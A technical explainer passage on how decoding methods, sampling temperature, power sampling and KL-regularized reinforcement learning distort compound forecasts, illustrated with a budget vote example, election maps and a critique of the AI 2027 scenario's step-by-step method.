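With 30 samples per sentence, the method did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala but worse for German. On a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, it averaged 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala test texts, compared with 24.3 for beam search, and scored 34.4 on German, compared with 37.1. Eikema and Aziz thought German might need more samples.

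The choice of similarity measure can bias minimum-Bayes-risk decoding. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a measure that favoured short translations made the output too short, and that the method still used common words too often. It didn't generally beat beam search, although it did better on two of four unfamiliar kinds of text. Its clearest advantage was in resisting isolated mistakes. When about 10% of the training examples repeated the source sentence instead of translating it, about half of beam search's outputs were copies, compared with less than 10% for minimum-Bayes-risk decoding.

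Researchers have since revived the method for large language models. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) treats a common form of majority voting as an example of it. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and the program keeps the most common final answer. Voting also looks for a mode, but only that of the final answer. Thousands of different chains can lead to the same answer, so that answer may have most of the probability even when every complete text is extremely rare.

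When the program compares ordinary text, it can usually choose only among the samples it has drawn. Tomov and colleagues compute structured answers that are not limited to those samples, and these answers did better than the best sample.

### A scenario made of likely steps

Written scenarios have the same problem as the ten-step project, and the time their steps take adds to the difficulty. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how AI might become superhuman during 2027. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and did it again.

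In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of personal views, Max Harms objected that imagining the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. He argued that a hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, but not by as much as a war or strict regulation could slow it down. Readers made the same point in online discussions of the AI 2027 scenario. A step that should take two months can finish at most two months early, but it can finish years late.

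Suppose ten steps must happen in sequence, and each independently takes one month with probability 0.2, two months with probability 0.5, or six months with probability 0.3. Adding up the most likely durations gives 20 months. But the average duration of a step is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3 months, so the expected total is 30 months. The median and the most likely total are also 30 months, and the chance of finishing within 20 months is only about 6%.

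Using each step's median wouldn't help, because the median is also two months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, mentions a related problem with its forecasting model in a 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Setting every parameter to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of the simulations.

In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they didn't know exactly when the technology would arrive, that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year of arrival is different from the sum of the most likely steps. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but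 the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for AI that matches top human experts was 2031.

This answers the claim that the headline date came from adding up steps, but readers still misread 2027 if they took it as the date by which the authors thought superhuman AI was more likely than not. AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, so the difference reflected both a change of statistic and a change of opinion.

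The objection applies better to the events in the story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland agrees that listing the most likely thing at each point might be "a bit degenerate". If a very surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely result every month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance of at least one such surprise over three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶, if the months are independent). Lifland says the team tried to avoid making the story too normal, but probably should have included more surprises.

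The team also started with broad questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and chose the answers they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the AIs' particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. This is a reasonable way to write a scenario, since any detailed story will be improbable, but readers shouldn't give the details as much weight as the broad claims.

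The forecast dates have since moved closer to the scenario's again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. An arrival in 2027 won't show that adding up the most likely steps was the right method, because a forecaster with a median of 2028 already thought an earlier arrival quite likely.

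## How greedy decoding changes a compound forecast

Greedy decoding always adds the most likely next token and never changes an earlier one. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, points out that it can therefore miss a high-probability text that starts with a less likely token. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), greedy decoding is still widely used. Harms criticised scenarios written by a similar method.

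Suppose a model's probabilities match the table for the budget example, and it writes one word for the vote and then one for yields. "Passes" has a probability of 0.60 and "fails" 0.40, so greedy decoding picks "passes". If the budget passes, yields fall with probability 0.32/0.60 = 0.53 and stay unchanged with probability 0.28/0.60 = 0.47, so it then picks "fall". The resulting answer, "passes, fall", has a joint probability of 0.32 and differs from both the joint mode ("fails, rise") and the list of part-by-part modes ("passes, rise").

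Suppose the model writes the word for yields first. "Rise" has a probability of 0.40, against 0.32 for "fall" and 0.28 for "unchanged". Yields rise only if the budget fails, so the next word is "fails", and the answer is the most likely joint outcome. The model assigns the same joint probabilities in both cases, but the two answers differ on both the budget and yields.

Unlike the part-by-part list, greedy decoding can't produce an impossible combination if the model's probabilities are right. Each result it adds has a probability above zero given the results already written.

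Random sampling gives the same joint probabilities whichever part is written first. If the program draws each word according to the model's probabilities, it writes "passes" 60% of the time and follows it with "fall" in 53% of those cases, so "passes, fall" comes up 32% of the time. With yields first, "fall" comes up 32% of the time and "passes" always follows. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that drawing one token at a time gives an exact sample from the joint distribution. So the distortion comes from always taking the most likely token, not from writing one token at a time.

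### Why the order of the parts matters

The probability of a joint outcome is the same in either order, because P(vote) × P(yields, given the vote) equals P(yields) × P(vote, given yields). But the order changes which probabilities greedy decoding compares at each step. It chooses the first part before anything else is fixed, so it compares marginal probabilities and always picks that part's most likely outcome. The 0.60 for "passes" is the sum of the probabilities of two joint outcomes, and the answer can name only one of them.

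Generating "fails, rise" takes one step with probability 0.40 and one with probability 1, whichever part comes first. If the vote comes first, greedy decoding picks "passes" (0.60) over "fails" (0.40). If yields come first, it picks "rise" (0.40) over the alternatives (0.32 and 0.28), then "fails" with probability 1.

In the rough calculation for the 2024 election, where a single polling error applied to all seven swing states, the order of the states determines which candidate greedy decoding predicts will win them all. If a model with those probabilities starts with Pennsylvania, where Harris led by one point, it picks Harris at 59%. A Harris win there makes it more likely that the polls underestimated her everywhere, so her chance in Arizona rises from 41% to 69%, and greedy decoding gives her all seven states. If the model starts with Arizona, the same reasoning gives Trump all seven.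 Alphabetical order would therefore produce a forecast of a Trump sweep, and ordering by electoral votes, which puts Pennsylvania first, would produce a forecast of a Harris sweep. Each sweep had a probability of 40.7%, so both are joint modes, but a reader shown only one would not know that the opposite result was equally likely.

Starting with the part that the forecaster is surest about doesn't always lead to the joint mode. In the budget example that part is the vote, and starting with it misses the mode. Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier, in *Joint Mode Estimation in Multi-Label Classification by Chaining*, report a proof that no choice of order always removes the problem. No order works in the earlier example from Hüllermeier and colleagues, where the joint mode is three noes but each part is more likely to be a yes. Greedy decoding starts with a yes whichever part comes first,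 so it can't reach the mode.

Classifier chains predict labels one at a time and use each prediction as an input to the next. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) notes that their accuracy also depends heavily on the order of the labels, partly because a mistake on an early label can affect all the later ones. In its experiments, choosing a separate order for each item clearly did better than using one fixed order.

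A trained model's probabilities in different orders also may not fit a single joint distribution. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in the tokens of a text in different orders. Yao took 1,000 passages of web text and computed the probability that the model gave to each passage's 128-token continuation when it revealed the tokens in different orders. A coherent joint distribution would give the same probability in every order, but the average log-probability per token ranged from −3.00 to −3.49, so the probability per token was about 1.6 times as high in the best order as in the worst. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so a user who wants the other order has to write a new prompt that asks for the parts in that order, and the two sets of probabilities need not agree.

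### How much greedy search can lose

Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier also worked out how bad greedy search can be for m yes/no parts when the model knows every probability exactly. The largest regrets, measured as before against the best possible report, are

subset 0/1 loss: 1/2 − 2^(−m)

Hamming loss: 1 − (2/m) × (2^(−1) + 2^(−2) + … + 2^(−m))

| Number of parts | Largest regret, subset 0/1 loss | Largest regret, Hamming loss |
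|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.800 |

These bounds are tight, so some distributions come as close to them as one likes.

When each part has two possible results, greedy search picks one with a conditional probability of at least 1/2 at every step, so its answer for m parts has a joint probability of at least 2^(−m). If the joint mode has a probability above 1/2, greedy search finds it, because the mode's next result has a conditional probability above 1/2 at every step. So when greedy search misses the mode, the mode has a probability of at most 1/2, and the regret is at most 1/2 − 2^(−m), which gives the first formula.

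For Hamming loss, the first i parts of a greedy answer are all correct with probability at least 2^(−i), so part i is correct at least that often. If a part is correct with probability p below 1/2, the opposite result would be correct with probability 1 − p, so the regret on that part is 1 − 2p. Substituting 2^(−i) for p and averaging over the parts gives the formula.

One example reaches both limits. Suppose that a struggling firm is very slightly more likely than not to survive each quarter, and that it never reopens once it closes. Over ten quarters taken in order, greedy search picks survival every time. That outcome has a probability of only about 0.001, while the joint mode, in which the firm closes in the first quarter, has a probability of almost 0.5. The greedy answer is also wrong about roughly 90% of the quarters on average, compared with 10% for "closed throughout". Lifland had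 a similar worry about scenarios in which nothing surprising ever happens. Starting with the last quarter and working backwards would solve the problem here, because the firm has almost certainly closed by then, and if it has closed by any quarter after the first, it had probably closed by the quarter before as well.

The losses in the budget example are much smaller. With the vote first, the regret is 0.08 in subset 0/1 loss and 0.04 in Hamming loss. With yields first, it is 0 and 0.10. (The table's formulas don't apply directly because yields have three possible results. The same argument gives a limit of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 for subset 0/1 loss.)

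Greedy search has no regret under either loss if the parts are independent or the most likely joint outcome has a probability of at least 0.5.

### Keeping several partial answers

A program could find the joint mode by checking every combination, but m yes/no parts have 2^m combinations. Dembczyński and colleagues describe a faster search that keeps partial answers in a list sorted by probability. At each step, the program takes the most likely partial answer off the list and extends it with each possible result for the next part. It adds an extension to the list only if its probability is at least 2^(−k), where the user chooses k. The search ends when the most likely item on the list is a complete answer. If the list runs out first, the program goes back to the partial answers whose extensions all fell below the threshold, completes them greedily and returns the most likely result.

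In the budget example with the vote first and k = 2, the threshold is 0.25. The list starts with "passes" (0.60) and "fails" (0.40). The program extends "passes" into "passes, fall" (0.32) and "passes, unchanged" (0.28). "Fails" is now the most likely item, so the program extends it into "fails, rise" (0.40), which goes to the top of the list. This answer is complete, so the search ends with the joint mode. Greedy search would have dropped "fails" at the first step.

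This works because a partial answer is at least as likely as any of its completions, so when a complete answer reaches the top of the list, nothing below it can lead to a more likely one. The list stays fairly short because the probabilities of partial answers of the same length add up to at most 1, so at most 2^k of them can each have a probability of 2^(−k) or more.

For m yes/no parts and exact probabilities, the search finds any joint mode with a probability above 2^(−k) in fewer than m × 2^k steps. Its regret in subset 0/1 loss is at most 2^(−k) − 2^(−m), which equals the greedy limit when k = 1 and zero when k = m. For the 35 Senate races, finding a most likely map with a probability above 0.1% would take fewer than about 36,000 steps (k = 10), compared with more than 34 billion complete maps. The guarantee helps little when the joint mode is extremely unlikely, as in the DNA alignments,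 because the search would need an enormous list and low regret means little when every possible report is almost certain to be wrong.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016) notes that beam search is equivalent to greedy search when that number is one and to exhaustive search when it is unlimited. With a number in between, it can still miss the mode. For the budget, keeping two partial answers is enough to find the mode, because the first step then keeps both "passes" and "fails".

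### Why a low temperature favours the wrong outcome

Many programs let the user set a temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The program raises each next-token probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 gives plain sampling, and a temperature close to 0 gives greedy decoding.

A low temperature does not necessarily make the most likely complete answers more common, though Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that it does a common misconception. Making complete answers more common in proportion to how likely they are requires the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to an exponent and then rescales. The table compares the two methods for the budget example with the vote first. An exponent of 2 corresponds to a temperature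 of 1/2, and an exponent of 4 to a temperature of 1/4.

| | Passes, fall | Passes, unchanged | Fails, rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Temperature, exponent 2 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Power distribution, exponent 2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Temperature, exponent 4 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Power distribution, exponent 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

As the exponent grows, sampling at a lower temperature gives the greedy answer more often and the joint mode less often, while the power distribution puts more probability on the joint mode.

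Temperature adds the probabilities of the two "passes" outcomes and then raises the sum to the exponent, while the power distribution raises each probability first and then adds. At exponent 2, temperature gives "passes" a weight of (0.32 + 0.28)² = 0.36 and "fails" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16. The power distribution gives "passes" a weight of 0.32² + 0.28² = 0.18 and "fails" the same 0.16. Squaring each outcome separately removes most of the advantage that "passes" had from covering two outcomes.

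*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling from the power distribution is the same as low-temperature sampling with a correction factor applied to each token. The factor is larger when a token leads to a few likely continuations than when it leads to many unlikely ones. "Fails" has only one continuation, so its factor is 1. The factor for "passes" is 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50, which reduces its weight from 0.36 to 0.18. The last token has no continuations, so power sampling and low-temperature sampling treat it identically. In the budget example, the two methods therefore give the same result if yields come first, because each result for yields allows only one result for the vote.

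Temperature sampling and the power distribution can differ almost completely, even for an answer with two tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves this with a construction that the budget can illustrate. Suppose the budget has a 1/11 chance of failing, with one possible consequence if it fails and 10,000 equally likely consequences if it passes. At exponent 2, temperature sampling gives failure a probability of about 1%, while the power distribution gives it about 99%.

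Neither figure is close to the forecaster's actual 9%. Both methods also change the probability of failure in the original example, from 0.40 to 0.31 at temperature 1/2 and to 0.47 under the power distribution. Plain sampling is therefore better than either method for estimating probabilities from many sampled answers.

### What power sampling has gained

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would mean adding up the powered probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with a program that writes an answer and then revises it repeatedly. For each revision, the program picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version at random. The chance of acceptance depends on the probability the model assigns to each version, old and new, and on how likely the program was to propose each one. Given enough revisions, the accepted versions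 follow the power distribution.

Karan and Du tested this on small models with an exponent of 4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems with plain sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the score to 78.5%. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 51.2% at a low temperature and 53.7% after the same training. In mathematics, lowering the temperature alone achieved more than three quarters of power sampling's improvement over plain sampling. Power sampling also generated about nine times as many tokens. Ji and colleagues later reduced the running time more than tenfold by estimating the correction factor from a few trial continuations.

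Zhou and colleagues improved the method by rewriting from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly increases. A chain of reasoning usually contains a few important decisions, such as which method of proof to use, and many tokens that only carry them out. In the budget example with the vote first, the program has to go back to the vote to turn "passes, fall" into "fails, rise", because rewriting the part about yields leaves the vote unchanged. On the mathematics problems, the new starting points raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B to 71.9%, from 67.4% with random ones.

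However, these programs probably don't sample from the power distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) found that they don't reach it with realistic amounts of computing. At high exponents, Karan and Du's program accepted revisions almost only when they made the text more likely, so it moved towards one likely text instead of exploring others. A faster method that develops 64 answers in parallel ended up with only six distinct beginnings.

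Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, which generates 16 answers at a low temperature, regularly replacing the less likely ones with copies of the most likely. It solved 70.0% of the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, almost as many as the parallel sampler (70.6%) and well above low temperature alone (63.1%). They conclude that the gains come from selecting likely texts.

Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly, to test whether it is a good target. One model scored 78.4% after this training, up from 75.4% when sampled at a low temperature. Another did slightly worse than with the parallel sampler, and a third began giving answers that were far too short. Short texts tend to have higher probabilities because their probabilities are products of fewer factors, which also helps explain why the most likely translation was often empty.

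Zhou and colleagues' results are some evidence against this. With a similar number of tokens, their method beat choosing the most likely of several low-temperature answers in five of six comparisons. But those comparisons measured accuracy, so their method could be finding better answers without reaching the power distribution either. The training method in *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) also seems to stop short of its target. It trains a model to write sharpened answers in one attempt, and it recovered 94% of the gain from sampling 16 candidates. But with a target exponent of 4, the models' token probabilities matched exponents of only 1.19 to 2.02.

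These experiments measure how often a model correctly answers questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, where texts to which the model assigns higher probability are more often right. They don't test whether power sampling finds the most likely outcome of an uncertain event.

### One outcome can have many wordings

The budget calculation assumed one word for each result, but a forecast can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model describes a successful vote as "passes" half the time and "gets through" the other half. The first word is then "passes" with probability 0.30, "gets" with probability 0.30 and "fails" with probability 0.40. Greedy decoding that starts with the vote now writes "fails" and then "rise". This is the joint mode, but greedy decoding finds it only because the probability of passing is split between two wordings.

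The same problem affects power sampling, which favours likely texts rather than likely outcomes. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it can raise the total probability of correct chains of reasoning while raising the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more. To measure the probability a model gives each answer, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the answer's different wordings. This is fairly easy for a short list of results, but harder for a long forecast that mentions its parts in passing.

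A next-token probability may also differ from the marginal probability of a part. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) studied models that list every label that applies to a text. At each step, the models tended to give almost all the probability to one label, even when several applied, and further training strengthened this tendency. The probability of the first label partly measures how likely the model is to mention it first, so a reader can't treat it as the chance that the label applies. The exact bounds for greedy search also no longer describe what the model does.

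### When a model reasons first

A model that reasons before it answers may settle on the whole combination before it writes any part of the final answer. The order of the parts would then make little difference. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning. Across three models and four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, the answer usually settled around the middle of the reasoning, often within a single sentence. Gemma 4 typically settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The study included only problems on which reasoning helped, so the results may not carry over to easy questions or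 to forecasts.

Order can still matter during the reasoning. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models puzzles with several correct solutions, each a complete combination, such as an assignment of five values to five people or objects. The models sampled their answers and mostly reasoned first, yet each kept returning the same solution to a puzzle far more often than expected by chance. They could nearly always find the other solutions when an extra clue ruled out the usual one.

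A simple procedure often predicted a model's usual solution. It starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, tries the values in the order the puzzle lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. On new versions of the puzzles, its solution matched a model's most common correct answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess. When Hou and Tang told the models which order to search in, the share of answers that matched the first solution in that order rose by 39 to 91 percentage points.

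All the solutions to these puzzles are equally correct, but the outcomes in a forecast have different probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether a reasoning model would choose "passes, fall" over a more likely "fails, rise". They do make it unsafe to assume that reasoning removes the effect of order, because a model that reasons about the vote first could settle on "passes" before it reasons about yields.

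## How training for one best answer changes a compound forecast

Plain sampling produces each joint outcome as often as it should only if the model's probabilities are right, and training can change those probabilities. Developers now train many language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes an answer, a program checks and scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For forecasts, the program can check answers to past questions whose results the model doesn't know.

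Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on many questions like the budget example, with results that follow the table. Let π(h) be the probability that the model gives answer h, and r(h) the average reward that h earns. The expected reward, the sum of π(h) × r(h) over all answers, is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest one. The model reaches that maximum by always giving the answer that earns it.

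The best answer depends on the grading. If only a fully correct answer earns a point, r(h) is the joint probability P(h), and the best answer is the joint mode, "fails, rise". It is right 40% of the time, while a model that samples from the table is right 0.32² + 0.28² + 0.40² = 34% of the time. If each correct part earns a point, the best answer is "passes, rise", which can't happen but earns 1.00 points on average, compared with 0.86 for sampling.

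*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can concentrate a model's probability on one outcome. Under idealised training, the ratio of a higher-reward outcome's probability to a lower-reward outcome's grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. Outcomes that the model already favours also tend to appear more often in training and have more influence on the updates. An outcome can therefore disappear even if it is as good as the one that replaces it.

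The averages here assume many similar questions, but each past case had only one outcome, and only that outcome earns full reward. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a single realised outcome can teach a model to rationalise it.

### What a penalty for change does

Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(h) is the starting model's probability of answer h, then

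KL(π‖p) = the sum of π(h) × log(π(h)/p(h)) over all answers.

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A number β sets the weight of the penalty, so training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π‖p).

Raising π(h) slightly changes this objective at a rate of r(h) − β × (log(π(h)/p(h)) + 1). At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every answer that the model gives, because otherwise moving some probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(h) gives

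π*(h) = p(h) × exp(r(h)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The table applies this to a model that starts with the correct probabilities.

| | Passes, fall | Passes, unchanged | Fails, rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| All-or-nothing reward, β = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| All-or-nothing reward, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
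| Reward per correct part, β = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Reward per correct part, β = 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

For example, with all-or-nothing reward and β = 0.1, "fails, rise" gets a weight of 0.40 × exp(0.40/0.1) = 21.8. The other two outcomes get 7.9 and 4.6, so training raises the probability of "fails, rise" from 0.40 to 21.8/34.3 = 0.64. With a reward for each correct part, "fails, rise" has an average reward of 0.80, while the other two have 0.92 and 0.88. Training then makes "fails, rise" the least likely of the three outcomes, although it was the most likely before.

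Sampling many answers to estimate the chance that the budget fails would give 64% for one model and 19% for the other. Both models started at the correct 40%, and these shifts are what their training objective produces.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety to this formula. The ratio of two answers' new probabilities is their old ratio multiplied by exp((difference in reward)/β), so small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. With a β of 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, the gap of 0.08 between the budget's two most likely outcomes multiplies the ratio by about 5 × 10³⁴. If two answers earn the same reward, their ratio doesn't change, so a good answer that the starting model rarely gave stays rare relative to an equally good one that it gave often.

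*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. This is true only in the sense that no probability reaches exactly zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the best answer's share of the probability. For the budget with all-or-nothing reward, that bound puts "fails, rise" above 99% when β is 0.016 or less.

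### How the impossible combination can return

With a reward for each correct part, "passes, rise" has the highest average reward, and exp(1.00/0.1) is about 22,000. But the formula multiplies this by the starting probability of 0, so the result is 0. The penalty for giving an answer the starting model never gives is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it.

However, the penalty reliably excludes only combinations to which the starting model gives zero probability, and a language model normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. Suppose the starting model mistakenly gives the impossible combination "passes, rise" a probability of 1% and keeps the other combinations in proportion to the table. Training with a reward for each correct part raises this to 3.5% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01. All-or-nothing reward lowers it to about 0.03% at β = 0.1 because the combination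 never receives a reward.

### Reverse and forward divergence

When a model is trained to match a target distribution, the KL divergence between them depends on which comes first. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), averages over the model's answers, so it mainly penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL, KL(target‖model), averages over the target's answers, so it mainly penalises the model for leaving out answers that are likely under the target.

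With the budget table as the target, a model that always answers "fails, rise" has a reverse KL of log(1/0.40) = 0.92 and an infinite forward KL, because it gives zero probability to two outcomes that can happen. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all six combinations has a forward KL of 0.70 and an infinite reverse KL, because it gives some probability to three outcomes that can't happen.

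The table has two peaks, one in which the budget passes and yields fall or stay unchanged, and one in which it fails and yields rise. Suppose a simple model must treat the vote and yields as independent. Minimising forward KL gives it the correct marginal probabilities but puts 48% of its probability on impossible combinations. Minimising reverse KL puts all of its probability on the first peak, so the budget is certain to pass, with a 53% chance that yields fall and a 47% chance that they stay unchanged. This forecast gives impossible combinations no probability, but it leaves out the 40% chance that the budget fails.

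This is why people call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) explains that the difference appears when a model is too limited to represent every peak of the target. A language model can make its forecast for yields depend on what it has written about the vote, so it can represent the budget table exactly. Both divergences are then smallest when the model's forecast matches the table.

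So the direction of the divergence can't explain the probabilities of 0.64 and 0.19 after training. The penalised objective equals β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*), so training minimises reverse KL towards π*, which is already lopsided. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that replacing the penalty with a forward KL changes the target and doesn't necessarily make the model cover all the good answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead attribute the collapse to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. But in their derivation, the target shrinks to the single highest-rewarded answer as the weight on randomness goes to zero, so a model that matched it under forward KL would also give one answer. The target therefore seems to be the better explanation, at least for models that can represent the whole distribution.

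Losing variety can be reasonable when each question has one correct answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards often makes a single attempt more accurate but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for a small model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the problems needed. A budget forecast needs that randomness because the result is still uncertain when the model makes its forecast.

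*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, minimises forward KL. This suggests that a model fine-tuned in this way on the complete results of past compound events would learn how often each result occurs.

### Rewarding a list of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, kept reinforcement learning but gave the reward to a list of answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reason once and then list K different answers, usually three. The reward is the number of listed answers that are correct, and a list with duplicates earns nothing. In a second version, the model also states a confidence qᵢ for each answer. The reward then becomes

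number of correct answers − the average of (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't. The subtracted term is a Brier score.

In principle, a model trained with this reward could learn to report the whole budget table. If the model can list three complete combinations, its best list contains the three possible outcomes, because one of them is always right. The Brier term is then lowest on average when their confidences are 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. If the model can give only one answer, the best choice is still "fails, rise", but with a stated confidence of 0.40 instead of implied certainty.

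Puri and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of question. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history and lists plausible diagnoses. HotPotQA-Modified contains trivia questions with some of the text needed to answer them removed. MBPP consists of short programming tasks that have several correct solutions. The comparison model was trained to give one answer, and its set of three answers came from running it three times. The results below are for the versions trained without a Brier term.

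| | Average correct, one-answer training | Average correct, list training | Top-1 accuracy, one-answer training | Top-1 accuracy, list training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| MBPP | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

"Average correct" is defined as the share of the three answers that are right, but the programming scores above 1 must be counts, so the rows aren't comparable. Top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of the first answer on the list, or of one chosen at random from the three separate answers. Listing also used less computation, with a set of three diagnoses averaging 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate answers.

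On DDXPlus, the model found more of the plausible diagnoses, but its first choice was right less often. List training may not have caused that drop, because top-1 accuracy also fell to 0.42 when Puri and colleagues asked the one-answer model for a list. That model's average-correct score was only 0.67 when asked for a list, and list training raised the score to 0.79 without lowering top-1 accuracy further. With the Brier term, top-1 accuracy was 0.55 for one-answer training and 0.43 for list training, so someone who needs a single diagnosis should still prefer a model trained to give one.

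The Brier term improved calibration most clearly in diagnosis. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, with answers grouped by confidence. The Brier term cut this error from 0.13 to 0.02 for the chance that at least one listed diagnosis is correct, and from 0.16 to 0.01 for the first diagnosis. On the programming tasks, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 for at least one correct answer and from 0.54 to 0.37 for the first answer, which still leaves the model badly overconfident.

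On the trivia questions, list training made calibration worse. With a Brier term, the calibration error for the first answer was 0.31 for the model trained to give a list and 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer. The list model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. Confidences that add up to 1 would be fine for the budget, which has exactly three possible outcomes. For the 35 Senate races, a forecaster trained this way might divide all its probability among three complete maps and leave none for the other 34 billion possible maps.

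The diagnoses also differ from joint outcomes because several can be correct for the same patient. Each confidence is therefore a marginal probability. To find the chance that at least one diagnosis is right, the method multiplies the chances that each is wrong, as if they were independent, and subtracts the product from one. This gave good calibration on DDXPlus. For the budget, a list such as "passes" at 0.60 and "yields rise" at 0.40 would earn a good Brier score without showing that the two never happen together. Puri and colleagues' experiments show that a model can learn to list and weigh alternatives in diagnosis, trivia and code. Extending this result to the joint distribution of future events is an inference, and it requires each listed answer to be a complete combination of outcomes.

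### Matching probabilities to rewards

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published another way to keep a model producing several good answers. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their method adds a target for each group, in which an answer's share is proportional to exp(reward/α), and penalises the squared difference between these shares and the model's own relative preferences.

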